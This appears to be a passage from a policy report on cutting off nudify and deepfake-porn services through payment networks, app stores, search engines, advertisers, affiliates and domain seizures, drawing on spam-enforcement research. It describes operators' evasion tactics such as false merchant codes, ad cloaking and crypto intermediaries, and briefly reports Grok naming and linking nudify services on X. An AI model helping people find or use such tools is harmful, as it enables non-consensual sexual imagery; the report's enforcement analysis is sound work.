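In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which part of a spam business is hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and used software to visit the sites. They focused on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and traced about 69,000 domain names to 45 sales organisations. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and their card issuer told them which acquirer handled each authorised purchase.

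The study found only 13 acquiring banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, handled the payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. This percentage is weighted by how much spam advertised each seller, so it is not a share of sales.

Other suppliers were concentrated too. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the advertised domain names. But a seller could buy another name for less than a dollar and rent another server nearly as easily. A new merchant account, by contrast, took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers could not find even a middleman who would provide one in under five days. Many sellers changed banks during the researchers' next four months of purchases, but only one bank appeared that was not already on the list.

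Levchenko and colleagues could only predict that closing merchant accounts would hurt the sellers. McCoy and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, could test this because card networks and trademark owners had started getting accounts closed. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011 and raised the fines for acquirers. Trademark owners made test purchases from counterfeit sellers and reported them to the card networks, which identified the acquirer and told it to deal with the merchant or face a fine.

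The researchers followed 40 sales organisations for over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They tried to place 676 orders, succeeded with 429, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, an account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened at the next purchase after an account stopped being used.

| Next purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, medicines (32 accounts) | Complaint, software (16 accounts) |
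|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints usually made sellers lose their banks but did not usually put them out of business. Medicine sellers failed slightly less often after a complaint than without one, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Only software sellers seem to have failed more often after a complaint, and that figure is based on six accounts out of 16.

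The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence that the software campaign worked. One organisation told its marketers in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. Somebody on a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," OEM being the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, news came that all such programmes had closed. But a Latvian bank that served these sellers collapsed at about the same time in an unrelated fraud, which caused part of the disruption.

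McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between the software and medicine trades to persistence. One large software maker complained about every seller, then about each new account the seller opened. Any bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint within weeks, so even banks that specialised in high-risk merchants had no reason to accept them. Complaints about medicines were less systematic, and the medicine sellers were richer. Still, being forced to change banks was expensive even for sellers who stayed in business, because the old bank often kept more than $1 million in revenue it had held back.

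### How the sellers adapted

The sellers soon tried to identify the investigators among their customers. Some called buyers to confirm their orders, and others demanded a photo ID or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. One marketer complained that only about 10 percent of orders went through after the seller began asking for ID. McCoy later reported in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that rogue payment companies had built systems to filter out test purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

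Two software sellers used a simpler defence. They stopped selling the complaining company's products but continued to sell pirated copies of other companies' software. They kept using the same banks because only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse.

Other sellers disguised their business. In 2010 close to 90 percent of the medicine purchases carried the correct business code. By mid-2012 nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the merchant account of a car rental agency in Spain. Such disguises are risky because they break the network's rules regardless of what the merchant sells, and a bank can close the account without waiting for a trademark owner to complain. A few sellers gave up on cards and tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin. By all accounts, the software sellers who tried to survive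 on PayPal and Bitcoin failed.

Like these businesses, nudify services rely on marketers who work for commission, so a seller who cannot collect money soon loses its advertising as well. But nobody is in the position of the software maker, which owns the trademark, knows that it gave no permission, and has the money and motive to keep complaining. The woman in a fake nude has no part in the payment and usually doesn't know which site made the picture.

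A regulator or a charity would therefore have to make the test purchases, which would not cost much. Buying once a month from each of the 181 sites on ISD's list, at $10 to $20 a purchase, would cost $22,000 to $43,000 a year, plus staff and a supply of fresh cards. The buyer would not have to upload anyone's photo, since buying credits is enough to reveal the acquirer. Some of the money would go to the operators, which is why ISD's researchers chose not to pay them. Levchenko and colleagues did pay sellers, but spent no more than $277 on any one of them.

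### The attorneys general ask for help

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general of US states and territories took up the idea and wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, the last two because they run Google Pay and Apple Pay. Kentucky, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Utah and Vermont led the bipartisan coalition (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

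The State Attorneys General (2025) asked each company to describe how, if at all, it finds and cuts off sellers of deepfake NCII and of the tools that make it, and to commit to doing more. They argued that it is not enough to act only when notified and that the companies should be "actively working to identify and remove" such sellers. As a precedent, they cited Mastercard's 2020 decision to stop processing payments for Pornhub over unlawful videos.

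The letter makes only a request, with no deadline or threat of a penalty. It opens by assuring the companies that the signatories respect their First Amendment rights. The signatories were probably cautious because of a 2015 case, in which a federal appeals court ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site with an adult section. The court treated the sheriff's letter as an unconstitutional threat. Officials may try to persuade a payment company to drop a customer, but they may not coerce it into suppressing lawful speech.

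Mastercard told the trade publication Payments Dive that it has "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigates when it sees or learns of specific cases. It did not say how hard it looks for such cases when no one has complained, which was the main point of the letter. The other five companies did not immediately comment. A spokesperson for Florida's attorney general, one of six state attorneys general who did not sign the letter, said that "more needs to be done".

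### What is behind the "pay by card" button

The attorneys general complained that sellers of deepfake tools display the payment companies' logos. In March 2026 ISD scanned its 181 sites for such signs and found references to these companies:

| Company | Sites |
|---|---|
| Square | 39 |
| Stripe | 27 |
| PayPal | 20 |
| Visa | 19 |
| Mastercard | 14 |
| SecuPay | 2 |
| CCBill | 1 |

These figures do not show how many sites can take cards, because anybody can copy a logo and ISD did not verify that the payments worked. ISD also found no evidence that the payment companies knew about the sites. The count for Square is especially doubtful, because an automatic search for the name might also match sites that offer square pictures. Of the 27 cases counted for Stripe, the scan detected a payment script in only two. The other 25 are mentions in the text, which are weaker evidence.

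ISD examined 28 sites by hand, following the payment process towards the company that handled the money, and found that some "pay by card" buttons lead to a cryptocurrency intermediary. The customer sees a familiar card form, but the operator receives cryptocurrency. The banks may see nothing that connects the payment to a nudify site, so the usual complaint to an acquirer would target the wrong merchant.

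This route still depends on the card system. An intermediary that charges cards needs its own acquirer, and card networks could penalise that acquirer if the intermediary keeps serving nudify sites. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity before a business serves them, would help only if the intermediary applied them to the operator receiving the money as well as to the person paying.

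Levchenko and colleagues had also suggested that American issuing banks refuse certain types of payment to acquirers known to serve spammers. The United States had already restricted some online gambling payments in this way. But an issuing bank that sees only a cryptocurrency purchase could not apply the rule without also blocking customers who buy cryptocurrency for other reasons.

At least four of the 28 sites and most nudify bots on Telegram accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app's own currency. Users can buy Stars through Apple's or Google's app store, which takes a commission. When they do, the card payment goes to Apple or Google, which no acquirer is likely to drop. Telegram is a better target for pressure because it issues Stars and could stop nudify bots from accepting them.

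One site with more than a million visitors a month also recruits people to receive customers' payments in their personal accounts and pass the money on. It promises them earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. To the company that runs the payment app, each transfer looks like a payment between private individuals. The company can close the accounts it discovers, but the site can recruit more people.

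Cryptocurrency is more important now than when the software sellers failed to survive on it. ISD's scan found references to it on 24 of the 181 sites, and the true number is probably higher because some payment systems create a new address for each sale, which a scan cannot detect. There are still few card networks, and merchant accounts are presumably still slow to replace, but operators depend less on cards, so card payments are a weaker chokepoint than they were in 2012.

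But operators' use of card logos and card forms suggests that their customers would rather not pay in cryptocurrency. A typical purchase is small and probably often impulsive, and some buyers will give up if they first have to open a cryptocurrency exchange account. So a cut-off probably reduces a site's income without closing it. Measuring the reduction would require sales figures from before and after a cut-off, which ISD did not have.

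ISD suggests that the business disruption measures in Britain's Online Safety Act could in principle apply to companies that handle money for these services, so British regulators may be able to do more than ask those companies to cut the services off. ISD considers it uncertain whether the measures would apply, particularly to cryptocurrency firms.

### Civitai gives up real people

The payment companies had much more influence over Civitai, an American site for sharing adapted image models. Its investors include the well-known venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and many of its users make lawful pictures. It sells memberships and "Buzz", a currency that users spend on generating images.

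Civitai first tried to satisfy the payment processors with partial measures. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily fluids, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It made content showing real people harder to find and stopped it from earning money, but did not yet ban it.

These concessions did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the company told users that the processor was about to leave and that they should buy Buzz while they could. The processor then left a day early without warning. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week, and credit cards again the following month.

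On May 22, the day the card payments stopped, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says that this was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that the company had to finish within the week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe. President Trump had signed one of them, the Take It Down Act, that month. The law may have made the payment companies more nervous, but they set the deadline.

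The demand came from the companies Civitai hoped to sign with next. A business that wants to accept ordinary card payments has to find a respectable replacement, which can set its own conditions. The spam studies did not show this advantage of payment pressure, because the sellers in them moved to banks that asked fewer questions.

In October 2025, Civitai split its business by turning Civitai Green into a separate site that allows only non-sexual content and accepts credit cards (Civitai, 2025). Users could still generate sexual images on the main site with a different type of Buzz. The company advertised "traditional payment options" as a feature of the new site, which suggests that the main site had not fully regained them.

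404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, also came under pressure from payment processors that summer and "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and celebrities. Meanwhile, users had organised to save the models Civitai was deleting. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the more than 5,000 models that later appeared on Hugging Face came from this effort. ISD cites research that had counted nearly 35,000 models of real people on public sites, most of them on marketplaces for adapted models. If that count is roughly right, most of the models probably did not reappear on Hugging Face, though copies survive on users' own computers.

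Civitai could ban depictions of real people and still have a business, but fake nudes of real people are a nudify site's product. No concession would make such a site acceptable to a respectable payment processor, so it has little reason to negotiate and a strong incentive to find another way to collect money.

### Lawful speech and the case for narrow rules

Civitai's ban also shows how payment pressure can remove too much. It covered any depiction of a real person, including pictures suitable for children, so a harmless caricature of a politician had to be removed along with the material for fake nudes. No court or legislature had prohibited such caricatures.

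Two video game shops caused a larger dispute in July 2025 when they restricted adult games. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to act over games depicting rape and incest. Valve removed a number of adult games from its shop, Steam, and banned content that breaches payment companies' standards. Itch.io, a smaller shop for independent games, hid its adult titles from search while it reviewed them, including many that had nothing to do with rape or incest.

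Mastercard denied having required restrictions on any game. Valve replied that the pressure had reached it through payment processors and their acquirers, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule on protecting the brand. Both accounts can be true, because an acquirer that fears a fine has a reason to interpret a vague rule strictly, and the processor and the shop have the same reason to be even stricter. A particular game can therefore disappear without anyone in the chain having decided that it should.

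Sex workers had faced this problem for years. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (Hamilton, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2024) explains that many large payment platforms forbid payments connected with sex work, even where the work is legal. It calls the result "payment inoperability", meaning that people cannot receive money from clients or use it for food and rent. In a composite case drawn from real experiences, a single mother sells her own pictures through a payment app that repeatedly disables her account. She almost misses her rent because she cannot withdraw her earnings.

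Some of the payment companies' rules are very broad. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, found that Amazon Pay prohibits "occult materials" and anything it considers generally offensive. Payment companies can also cut off a customer without a useful explanation. EFF, which campaigns for civil liberties online, describes how the couple behind Soulseek, a music-sharing community, twice suddenly lost the ability to collect payments over 17 years.

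These are good objections to vague rules and secret decisions, but weaker ones to a cut-off aimed at nudify services. A card network could prohibit tools that turn a photo of a real person into a sexual image without verifying that person's consent. This rule would not affect games with invented characters, caricatures of politicians, or sex workers selling their own pictures. It would also be easier to apply than a rule about brand damage, because an investigator can usually see from a site's pages what it sells and whether it checks consent.

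The trademark complaints offer a reasonable model for the procedure. Each started from a test purchase and concerned one merchant account, so there was specific evidence the merchant could dispute. An acquirer could send this evidence to the merchant, stop new sales and allow perhaps two weeks for an appeal. The money the acquirer already holds back would cover refunds in the meantime, so it would not need to freeze the merchant's other earnings. An honest business could appeal by showing how it verifies consent. Most nudify operators would probably not appeal, because they would have to identify themselves.

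A narrow rule is more work for the acquirer than a broad one, however, because somebody has to check each merchant. Banks will tend to drop whole categories of customers if they have to do this work themselves and pay a fine for every mistake. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by making the test purchases itself and publishing a list of confirmed nudify services, with a right of appeal. The card networks could then fine only acquirers that continue to serve a listed merchant.

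## App stores, search engines and advertising

Companies that run search engines, app stores and advertising platforms can make a nudify service harder to find, while losing card payments hurts the service only after customers have found it. Many of these companies already have rules against such services. The effect of enforcing those rules would depend on how visitors reach the services.

### How visitors reach the largest sites

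ISD used SimilarWeb's estimates to break down the 161 million visits that the ten busiest sites on its list received between December 2025 and February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share | Who could reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 million | 52.5% | No search engine or advertising platform |
| From search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo |
| From links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | The owners of those websites |
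| From social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | YouTube, X, Reddit, Meta |
| From display ads | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

A visit counts as direct if the visitor typed the address, used a bookmark or left no trace of where they came from. If every search engine delisted the ten sites (removed them from its results), the sites would at first lose at most a quarter of their visits. The actual loss would be smaller because some searchers already know the site's name and could reach it another way. If half of the searchers did so, the sites would lose about one visit in eight.

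Over a longer period, the loss could exceed a quarter. Many people who type in a site's address may first have found it through a search. Some visits from other websites also start with a search, since search results include articles that rank nudify sites and link to them. Delisting would therefore reduce the number of new customers, and direct visits would fall as existing customers lost interest. That could take a long time, because the most popular services appear to have a reliable stream of repeat customers, according to Indicator.

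A new site has no repeat customers, so it probably needs search results, links and ads far more than the ten largest sites do. Delisting should therefore be most useful just after a court or supplier has closed a popular site, when its replacement needs customers. Operators can partly get around delisting by using a Telegram channel to send old customers a new address. ISD found Telegram channels, bots or affiliate groups on a clear majority of the 28 sites it examined by hand.

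### Apps in Apple's and Google's stores

SimilarWeb's website figures leave out people who nudify photos with a phone app. App developers depend on the stores more than website owners depend on search engines. Apple and Google review an app before listing it, show it to people who search the store, and process payments inside it, keeping up to 30 percent. They can cut off new customers by removing an app, and cut off the income too by closing the developer's account.

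Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps. The Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit research group, tested their enforcement in *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026. Its staff searched both app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and added apps from a list CNBC had shared. They then uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional, clothed women to the apps. They asked image and video generators to undress the women, and used face-swap apps to put the women's faces on pictures of naked bodies. If an app had no free features, they looked at the templates it advertised.

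The testers found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Since 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that people had downloaded them more than 705 million times and spent $117 million on them.

The download figure is a poor measure of how many people make fake nudes because it includes everyone who installed a popular photo or face-swap app for another purpose. The testers also counted apps that would only put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Revenue averages about 17 cents per download, which is consistent with most users never paying.

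The Tech Transparency Project suggests that this revenue may have made Apple and Google less vigilant, but the cost of testing every photo app properly is a more likely explanation. Thirty percent of $117 million is $35 million, earned over the apps' lifetime and split between two companies that each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Apple removed 28 of the apps by its own count, and Google removed 31, more than half of those on each company's list. Both removed them after outsiders sent the list, having found many of the apps by searching for obvious words.

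The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, examined the search systems of Apple's and Google's app stores. The group's staff searched for seven terms, including "nudify", "deepfake" and "face swap", from newly created accounts and tested the top ten results for each term. Of the 46 different apps that came up in Apple's store, 18 could undress women or show them scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's.

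The stores also promoted some of these apps. In three of the seven searches in Apple's store, the top result was an ad for an app that could make fake nudes. When a tester typed "AI NS", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and that search led to several more nudify apps. Apple's suggestions led to nine such apps in total, and Google's to two. Of the apps the group identified, 31 had age ratings that allowed minors to use them. After the group and Bloomberg News contacted the companies, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

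The apps in the April investigation had 483 million downloads, fewer than those in January. The group selected the apps differently the second time, so the lower figure doesn't show that the trade shrank.

Retests of some of January's apps were more encouraging. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart had all produced nude images in January but refused to by the spring, although they would still put a woman in a bikini. For a general photo app, the threat of removal may therefore achieve more than removal, because the developer can keep the app and its harmless customers by adding a filter, whereas a developer whose app has been removed can submit another under a new name.

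### Why app reviewers miss them

In March 2026, ISD searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words that sellers commonly use to promote nudify apps, and found many apps. The same searches found none in June. ISD concludes that Apple and Google had acted against apps that openly call themselves nudify or undress tools. The searches cannot show whether the companies removed the apps or only stopped showing them for those words.

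Many other apps can do the same under a more innocent name. Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and found that 109 could make fake nudes. Another 16 refused only some attempts. The remaining 30, or about one in five, apparently refused every time.

Face-swap apps are hard for app store reviewers to assess because the user can supply the sexual image. The developer describes the app as a way to put a friend's face into a funny picture, and a reviewer who tests it with one sees nothing wrong. A user can later upload a pornographic picture, and the app will put the friend's face into that. AppleInsider calls this a "dual use" problem.

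Developers can also advertise the forbidden use outside the store. Google Play rated Swap Faces in Videos, an app with over 100,000 downloads, as suitable for everyone. Indicator found hundreds of ads for the app on Meta's platforms, including one that appeared repeatedly and showed a famous actress's face on a woman about to perform oral sex. A reviewer would have learned much more from the ads than from the store page. Google deleted the app after Indicator contacted the company.

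Apps that generate pictures from a written request usually run their image model on a server, so a developer can loosen its filters after an app store approves the app, without submitting a new version. Some developers may not know what their app can do. One app that undressed a test picture was using xAI's Grok to generate images, although Grok's own app refused such requests in the same investigation. The developer, based in Tokyo, said he'd had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and tightened the settings.

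Reviewers could catch most of these apps with the Tech Transparency Project's test, which required only an AI-generated photo, a nude picture for the face-swap apps, and a one-sentence prompt asking the other apps to remove the clothes. Apple and Google could run this test on every app that edits pictures of people and repeat it at irregular intervals to catch developers who change the settings later.

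App stores would have to decide what counts as a failure, and the bikini cases are disputed. The Tech Transparency Project says they violate Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. Kindroid, which makes AI companions, replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for the face-swap app Reface said that Google had investigated its templates, which include women in bikinis, and found them fully compliant. A store could avoid most of this argument by starting with nudity, which its rules clearly prohibit.

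In October 2026, Apple changed its guidelines to ban apps that hide a nudify feature inside an ordinary photo tool. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) notes that Apple's rules already prohibited them. The new wording may make removals easier to justify, but it doesn't help reviewers find the apps. About two weeks after the change, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes.

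Sherman, a campaign director at the feminist organisation UltraViolet, also cites a newer Tech Transparency Project figure of $3.9 billion in revenue from nudify apps. That is about 32 times the Tech Transparency Project's April figure of $122 million, but it includes revenue from Grok, a general chatbot that people presumably subscribe to mostly for other reasons. The April figure is a better starting point for estimating what nudify apps earn, though it also includes money people spent on harmless pictures.

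### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters about eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, most of them advertised as face-swap tools. According to TechSpot, Chiu argued that Apple and Google were "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of deepfake pornography because they host the apps, handle customers' payments and keep a share.

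Chiu has a stronger legal basis now than when he sued the operators of nudify websites in 2024. California law now covers anyone who knowingly facilitates the creation of nonconsensual deepfake pornography, or recklessly aids or abets it, and a 2025 law lets victims sue such intermediaries, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report. Chiu therefore does not have to show that Apple or Google made any images.

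He would still have to show that the companies acted knowingly or recklessly, so the letters list earlier warnings, including the Tech Transparency Project's findings in January and April. They also state that the companies had known for almost a year about their role in processing illegal purchases. After several such warnings, a company can hardly claim it was unaware of the problem, though it may still claim it didn't know about a particular app.

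Apple replied that it prohibits nudify apps, had removed three of the listed apps and was closing their developers' accounts. The letters warned both companies of civil penalties and gave them 28 days, until mid-August, to contact the city. Chiu does not appear to have sued either company by early December, when UltraViolet was still urging state attorneys general to act against the app stores.

Even if the companies had complied fully, they would have removed only 13 apps, compared with the 109 that failed the Cornell and Georgetown test. A lawsuit could achieve more if it led to a court order or settlement requiring the companies to test apps before approving them. Without that requirement, officials have to find each app themselves and send another letter to get it removed.

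British officials have less power over app stores. Under the Online Safety Act, search engines must assess and reduce the risk that people will use them to find illegal content, but app stores do not have to make the same assessments. ISD recommends extending the duty to them. The European Union already requires Apple and Google to make such assessments, and both companies list app checks and developer rules among their safeguards.

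### Ads on Facebook and X

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, to stop it from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Meta sued in Hong Kong, so it avoided the problem San Francisco has with its European defendants of enforcing a judgment abroad. But even a complete victory would bind only this one advertiser, which could still find customers elsewhere.

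Many other advertisers promote nudifiers. Indicator counted more than 25,000 nudifier ads on Meta's platforms in 2025. That total includes the months before the lawsuit, so it doesn't measure the lawsuit's effect, but the ads clearly continued afterward. At least 4,431 had appeared since December 4 alone, leading to 13 websites and six apps. Some of the advertised services did not deliver nudes, and Indicator suspects that scammers had joined the trade.

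Advertisers changed their methods to get past Meta's checks. Patane studied four networks of Facebook pages that ran ads for nudify services between August 2025 and March 2026. The ads avoided words like "undress" and promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos instead. Black boxes or emojis hid parts of the pictures. One group of 20 pages advertised ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to sites that looked the same.

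Some of those addresses used cloaking, which shows an automated checker a harmless page and sends human visitors to the real service. A checker that only reads the ad and visits the link once from a recognisable computer will approve the ad. Meta could click on ads from ordinary phones and home connections, and check again after approval.

Meta could also put pressure on the businesses that bring it advertisers. One of the four networks ran ads for four nudify services, which suggests to Patane that somebody was selling advertising to all four services. In July 2026, the Tech Transparency Project reported that thousands of ads for nudify apps carried the name of GatherOne, one of Meta's key advertising partners in China. If Meta charged such partners for every prohibited ad, they would have a reason to check their customers, as an acquirer does when a card network can fine it.

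Stopping ads on Facebook and Instagram would barely affect the largest nudify sites. The two platforms sent the ten busiest sites about 855,000 visits in three months, or half a percent of their total traffic. This may be an underestimate, because a visitor who passes through a disguised page may count as coming from another website. But Indicator found that ads on Meta's platforms mostly promote smaller services, while the most popular services get many of their customers through adult websites and content creators. A ban on these ads would mainly make it harder for small services to grow, and many people who weren't looking for a nudify tool would no longer see ads for one.

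X has a simpler problem but has not solved it. Since April 2025, about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated, have promoted one prominent nudify service on X. Patane counted more than 74,000 of their posts up to the end of February 2026, all variations on 16 templates. Because the average account posted fewer than two times, X would gain little by suspending accounts after they post. It could block the templates or, better, the link, because every post leads to the same service. ISD found that users could still open all ten of the busiest sites through links on X, although X's rules prohibit links to harmful websites.

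The automated posts got almost no response, so they may bring in few customers. ISD found that promotional posts with video got about 42 times as much engagement as text-only posts. YouTube, where people post videos about nudify tools and share discount codes for them, sent the ten sites 1.8 million visits, compared with 1.3 million from X. A platform that wants to reduce visits should therefore start with the videos people watch rather than with spam accounts, even though spam accounts are easier to count.

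### Customers who advertise for a reward

Affiliates do much of this promotion by sharing links that contain a personal code, and they earn a commission of up to 40 percent on purchases made through those links. At least 12 of the 181 sites on ISD's list have a page for affiliates, and ISD considers affiliate promotion common across the industry.

Smaller rewards lead ordinary customers to advertise the services. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied 78,308 posts and comments written between June and November 2025 in six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. Of these, 3,683 mentioned a commercial nudify service, and two-thirds of those contained a referral link. One service offered customers two free credits if a friend bought credits. More than 380 replies to one post about a Telegram bot contained referral links, some probably posted by automated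 accounts.

The average promoter in the study posted links only 2.4 times, so banning promoters one by one would be slow and ineffective. Changing promoters' rewards might work better. The service with the most mentions changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could end its reward programmes and remove credits from customers' accounts. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the later ones came from users complaining about lost credits.

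This fits the idea that people promote a service because they get something for it. But the evidence comes from one service and shows only that the events coincided, and the lost credits may have angered users enough to drive them away regardless of the rewards. Some moved to other services. Medeiros and colleagues also measured Reddit mentions, not visits or sales, so the service may have lost free advertising without losing many customers.

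The company made this change itself, and regulators can't expect other operators to do the same. Regulators could instead approach the suppliers that help run the rewards. One large site runs its affiliate programme on standard software sold to online shops, and the software's maker could close the site's account. Building a replacement or finding another supplier would be inconvenient for the operator but not very difficult. Payments to affiliates are harder to stop, because the programme makes them weekly in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar.

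Reddit is in a better position to interrupt the links. Medeiros and colleagues found the posts with little more than a list of 54 service names, and a hand check of 400 results turned up only one mistake. Reddit could use a similar list to hold back posts that combine a service's name with a referral code, which would not affect people who name a service to warn others about it. The list would need regular updates because it would miss any service not yet added.

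### Removing search results

Affiliates also target search engines. Patane found promotional PDFs on dozens of university and government websites, including those of Harvard Business School and state agencies in California and New York. Affiliates put them there because search engines tend to treat these sites as reliable, and each file contained buttons leading to a nudify service or similar site. Patane also found 54 public conversations on the AI platform Blackbox.ai in which users asked for promotional articles, with instructions such as "ready to rank on Google". In 22 of them, the requested articles were for the same service that the 45,000 accounts on X promoted.

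ISD found nudify tools on the first page of results on Google, Bing and Yahoo in Britain, often through articles recommending them, including one on a website about crochet. Delisting the nudify sites would leave these articles in the results. A search engine can't reasonably delist a university's whole website because of one PDF promoting these tools, so it has to remove individual pages, and affiliates can produce more of them with a chatbot in minutes.

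The 47 attorneys general who wrote to payment companies in August 2025 also asked search companies to restrict results for people looking for deepfake tools. A search engine could answer a search for "undress app" with news, legal information and help for victims, and leave out pages that link to a tool. This would cover new sites without anyone having to report them. It would not stop people who search for a service by name, so search engines would also need to delist known sites.

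Google's own products show that it can recognise requests for nudify apps. When ISD asked six chatbots for a list of these apps, all six refused, including Google's Gemini, while Google's search engine gave links on its first page. Chatbots are an imperfect model, however. Grok also refused ISD's request, but Patane found it naming nudify services and linking to them on X when users asked which app had altered a picture.

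Search engines have a better reason than chatbots to answer some queries about nudify services. A victim may search for the site a classmate used, and a parent or journalist may want to know how it works. Removing every page that mentions a nudify service would hide the articles they need. Search engines can avoid most of that harm by removing only pages that link to a service to promote it, although someone has to distinguish those pages from the articles.

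Australia's eSafety regulator went beyond requests in May 2026, when it threatened to have search engines delist the provider in Argentina. The provider evidently closed its services to Australians within weeks, so eSafety did not need to carry out the threat.

The service received nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. If a quarter of them came through search, as on the ten largest sites, delisting would have put about 10,000 at risk. The provider gave up all 40,000, so the loss of search traffic alone does not explain its decision. The provider may have expected other countries to follow Australia's example.

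## Seizing domain names and blocking access

People who already know a nudify site's address can still visit it after it is delisted. Officials can keep many of them out by making the address stop working.

When somebody types a domain name into a browser, the browser requests the numerical address of the website's server from the domain name system, a directory shared across the internet. The visitor's internet provider usually performs this lookup. The registry, which runs a whole ending such as .com, keeps the master list of names with that ending, and the registrar, which sold the name, can change the owner's entry on the list. Any of these companies can stop the visitor from reaching the website without touching the website itself.

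### Suspension, seizure and blocking

| | Registrar suspends the name | Court orders a seizure | Internet providers block the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | The registrar | A judge, and the registry or registrar | The country's internet providers, usually under an order |
| What a visitor sees | An error, as if the site did not exist | A notice from police or prosecutors | An error or a notice, in that country only |
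| What the operator loses | The use of the name | Control of the name | Visitors in that country who do not evade the block |
| What survives | Server, image model, customer list | The same, unless police also take the server | Everything, including the name |

A registrar can suspend a domain name within hours because it only has to decide that the customer broke its terms of service. No judge reviews the decision, so mistakes are more likely. A seizure takes longer because officials must first convince a judge, but the owner can't then move the name to a more lenient registrar. Blocking by internet providers is the weakest method. The site still works in every other country, and visitors can evade the block with a VPN. If the provider blocks only the DNS lookup, visitors can also switch to another company's lookup service.

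An operator whose domain is seized but who still has the server, the model and the customer list can attach a new name to them. In December 2018, the FBI seized the domains of several booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim offline by flooding the connection with traffic. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that three days later, one booter was among the million most popular websites under a new name. The operator had registered that name in June and kept it in reserve. The researchers' old logins still worked, so the customer accounts had survived too.

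After a seizure, bookmarks, search results, ads and affiliates' posts that use the old name all lead to a police notice until somebody updates them. The damage to the operator depends on how many customers find the new name.

### Why a .com name is within American reach

Verisign, a company in Virginia, runs the .com registry. An American judge can order it to redirect any .com name, regardless of where the owner lives, where the name was bought or where the server is, because the court needs jurisdiction only over Verisign. This can disable a name before anyone has identified its owner, whereas San Francisco has spent two years trying to serve papers on nudify operators abroad.

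Verisign also runs .net and .cc. The .cc ending officially belongs to Australia's Cocos Islands, and Itai Tech used it for Undress.cc, the site Ofcom fined the company over. An operator who wants to avoid American courts has to choose an ending whose registry is outside the United States, such as Russia's .ru. This is cheap and easy, although customers may hesitate to enter their card details on a site with an unfamiliar address.

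### CFAKE and SOCFAKE

On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com in the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The sites published fake sexual images of famous women, including heads of state, journalists and athletes, and visitors could browse them by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the US Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, describes the operation.

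Italy's cybercrime police had told American officials about the website. The Americans investigated and shared their evidence with prosecutors in Paris, who opened a parallel investigation with the French gendarmerie. A U.S. federal judge found probable cause that somebody was using the domains to commit crimes under the new act, and issued a warrant. French officers arrested a suspect in Nice the morning after the seizure and also seized cryptocurrency. TechSpot reports that visitors to both sites now see law enforcement notices.

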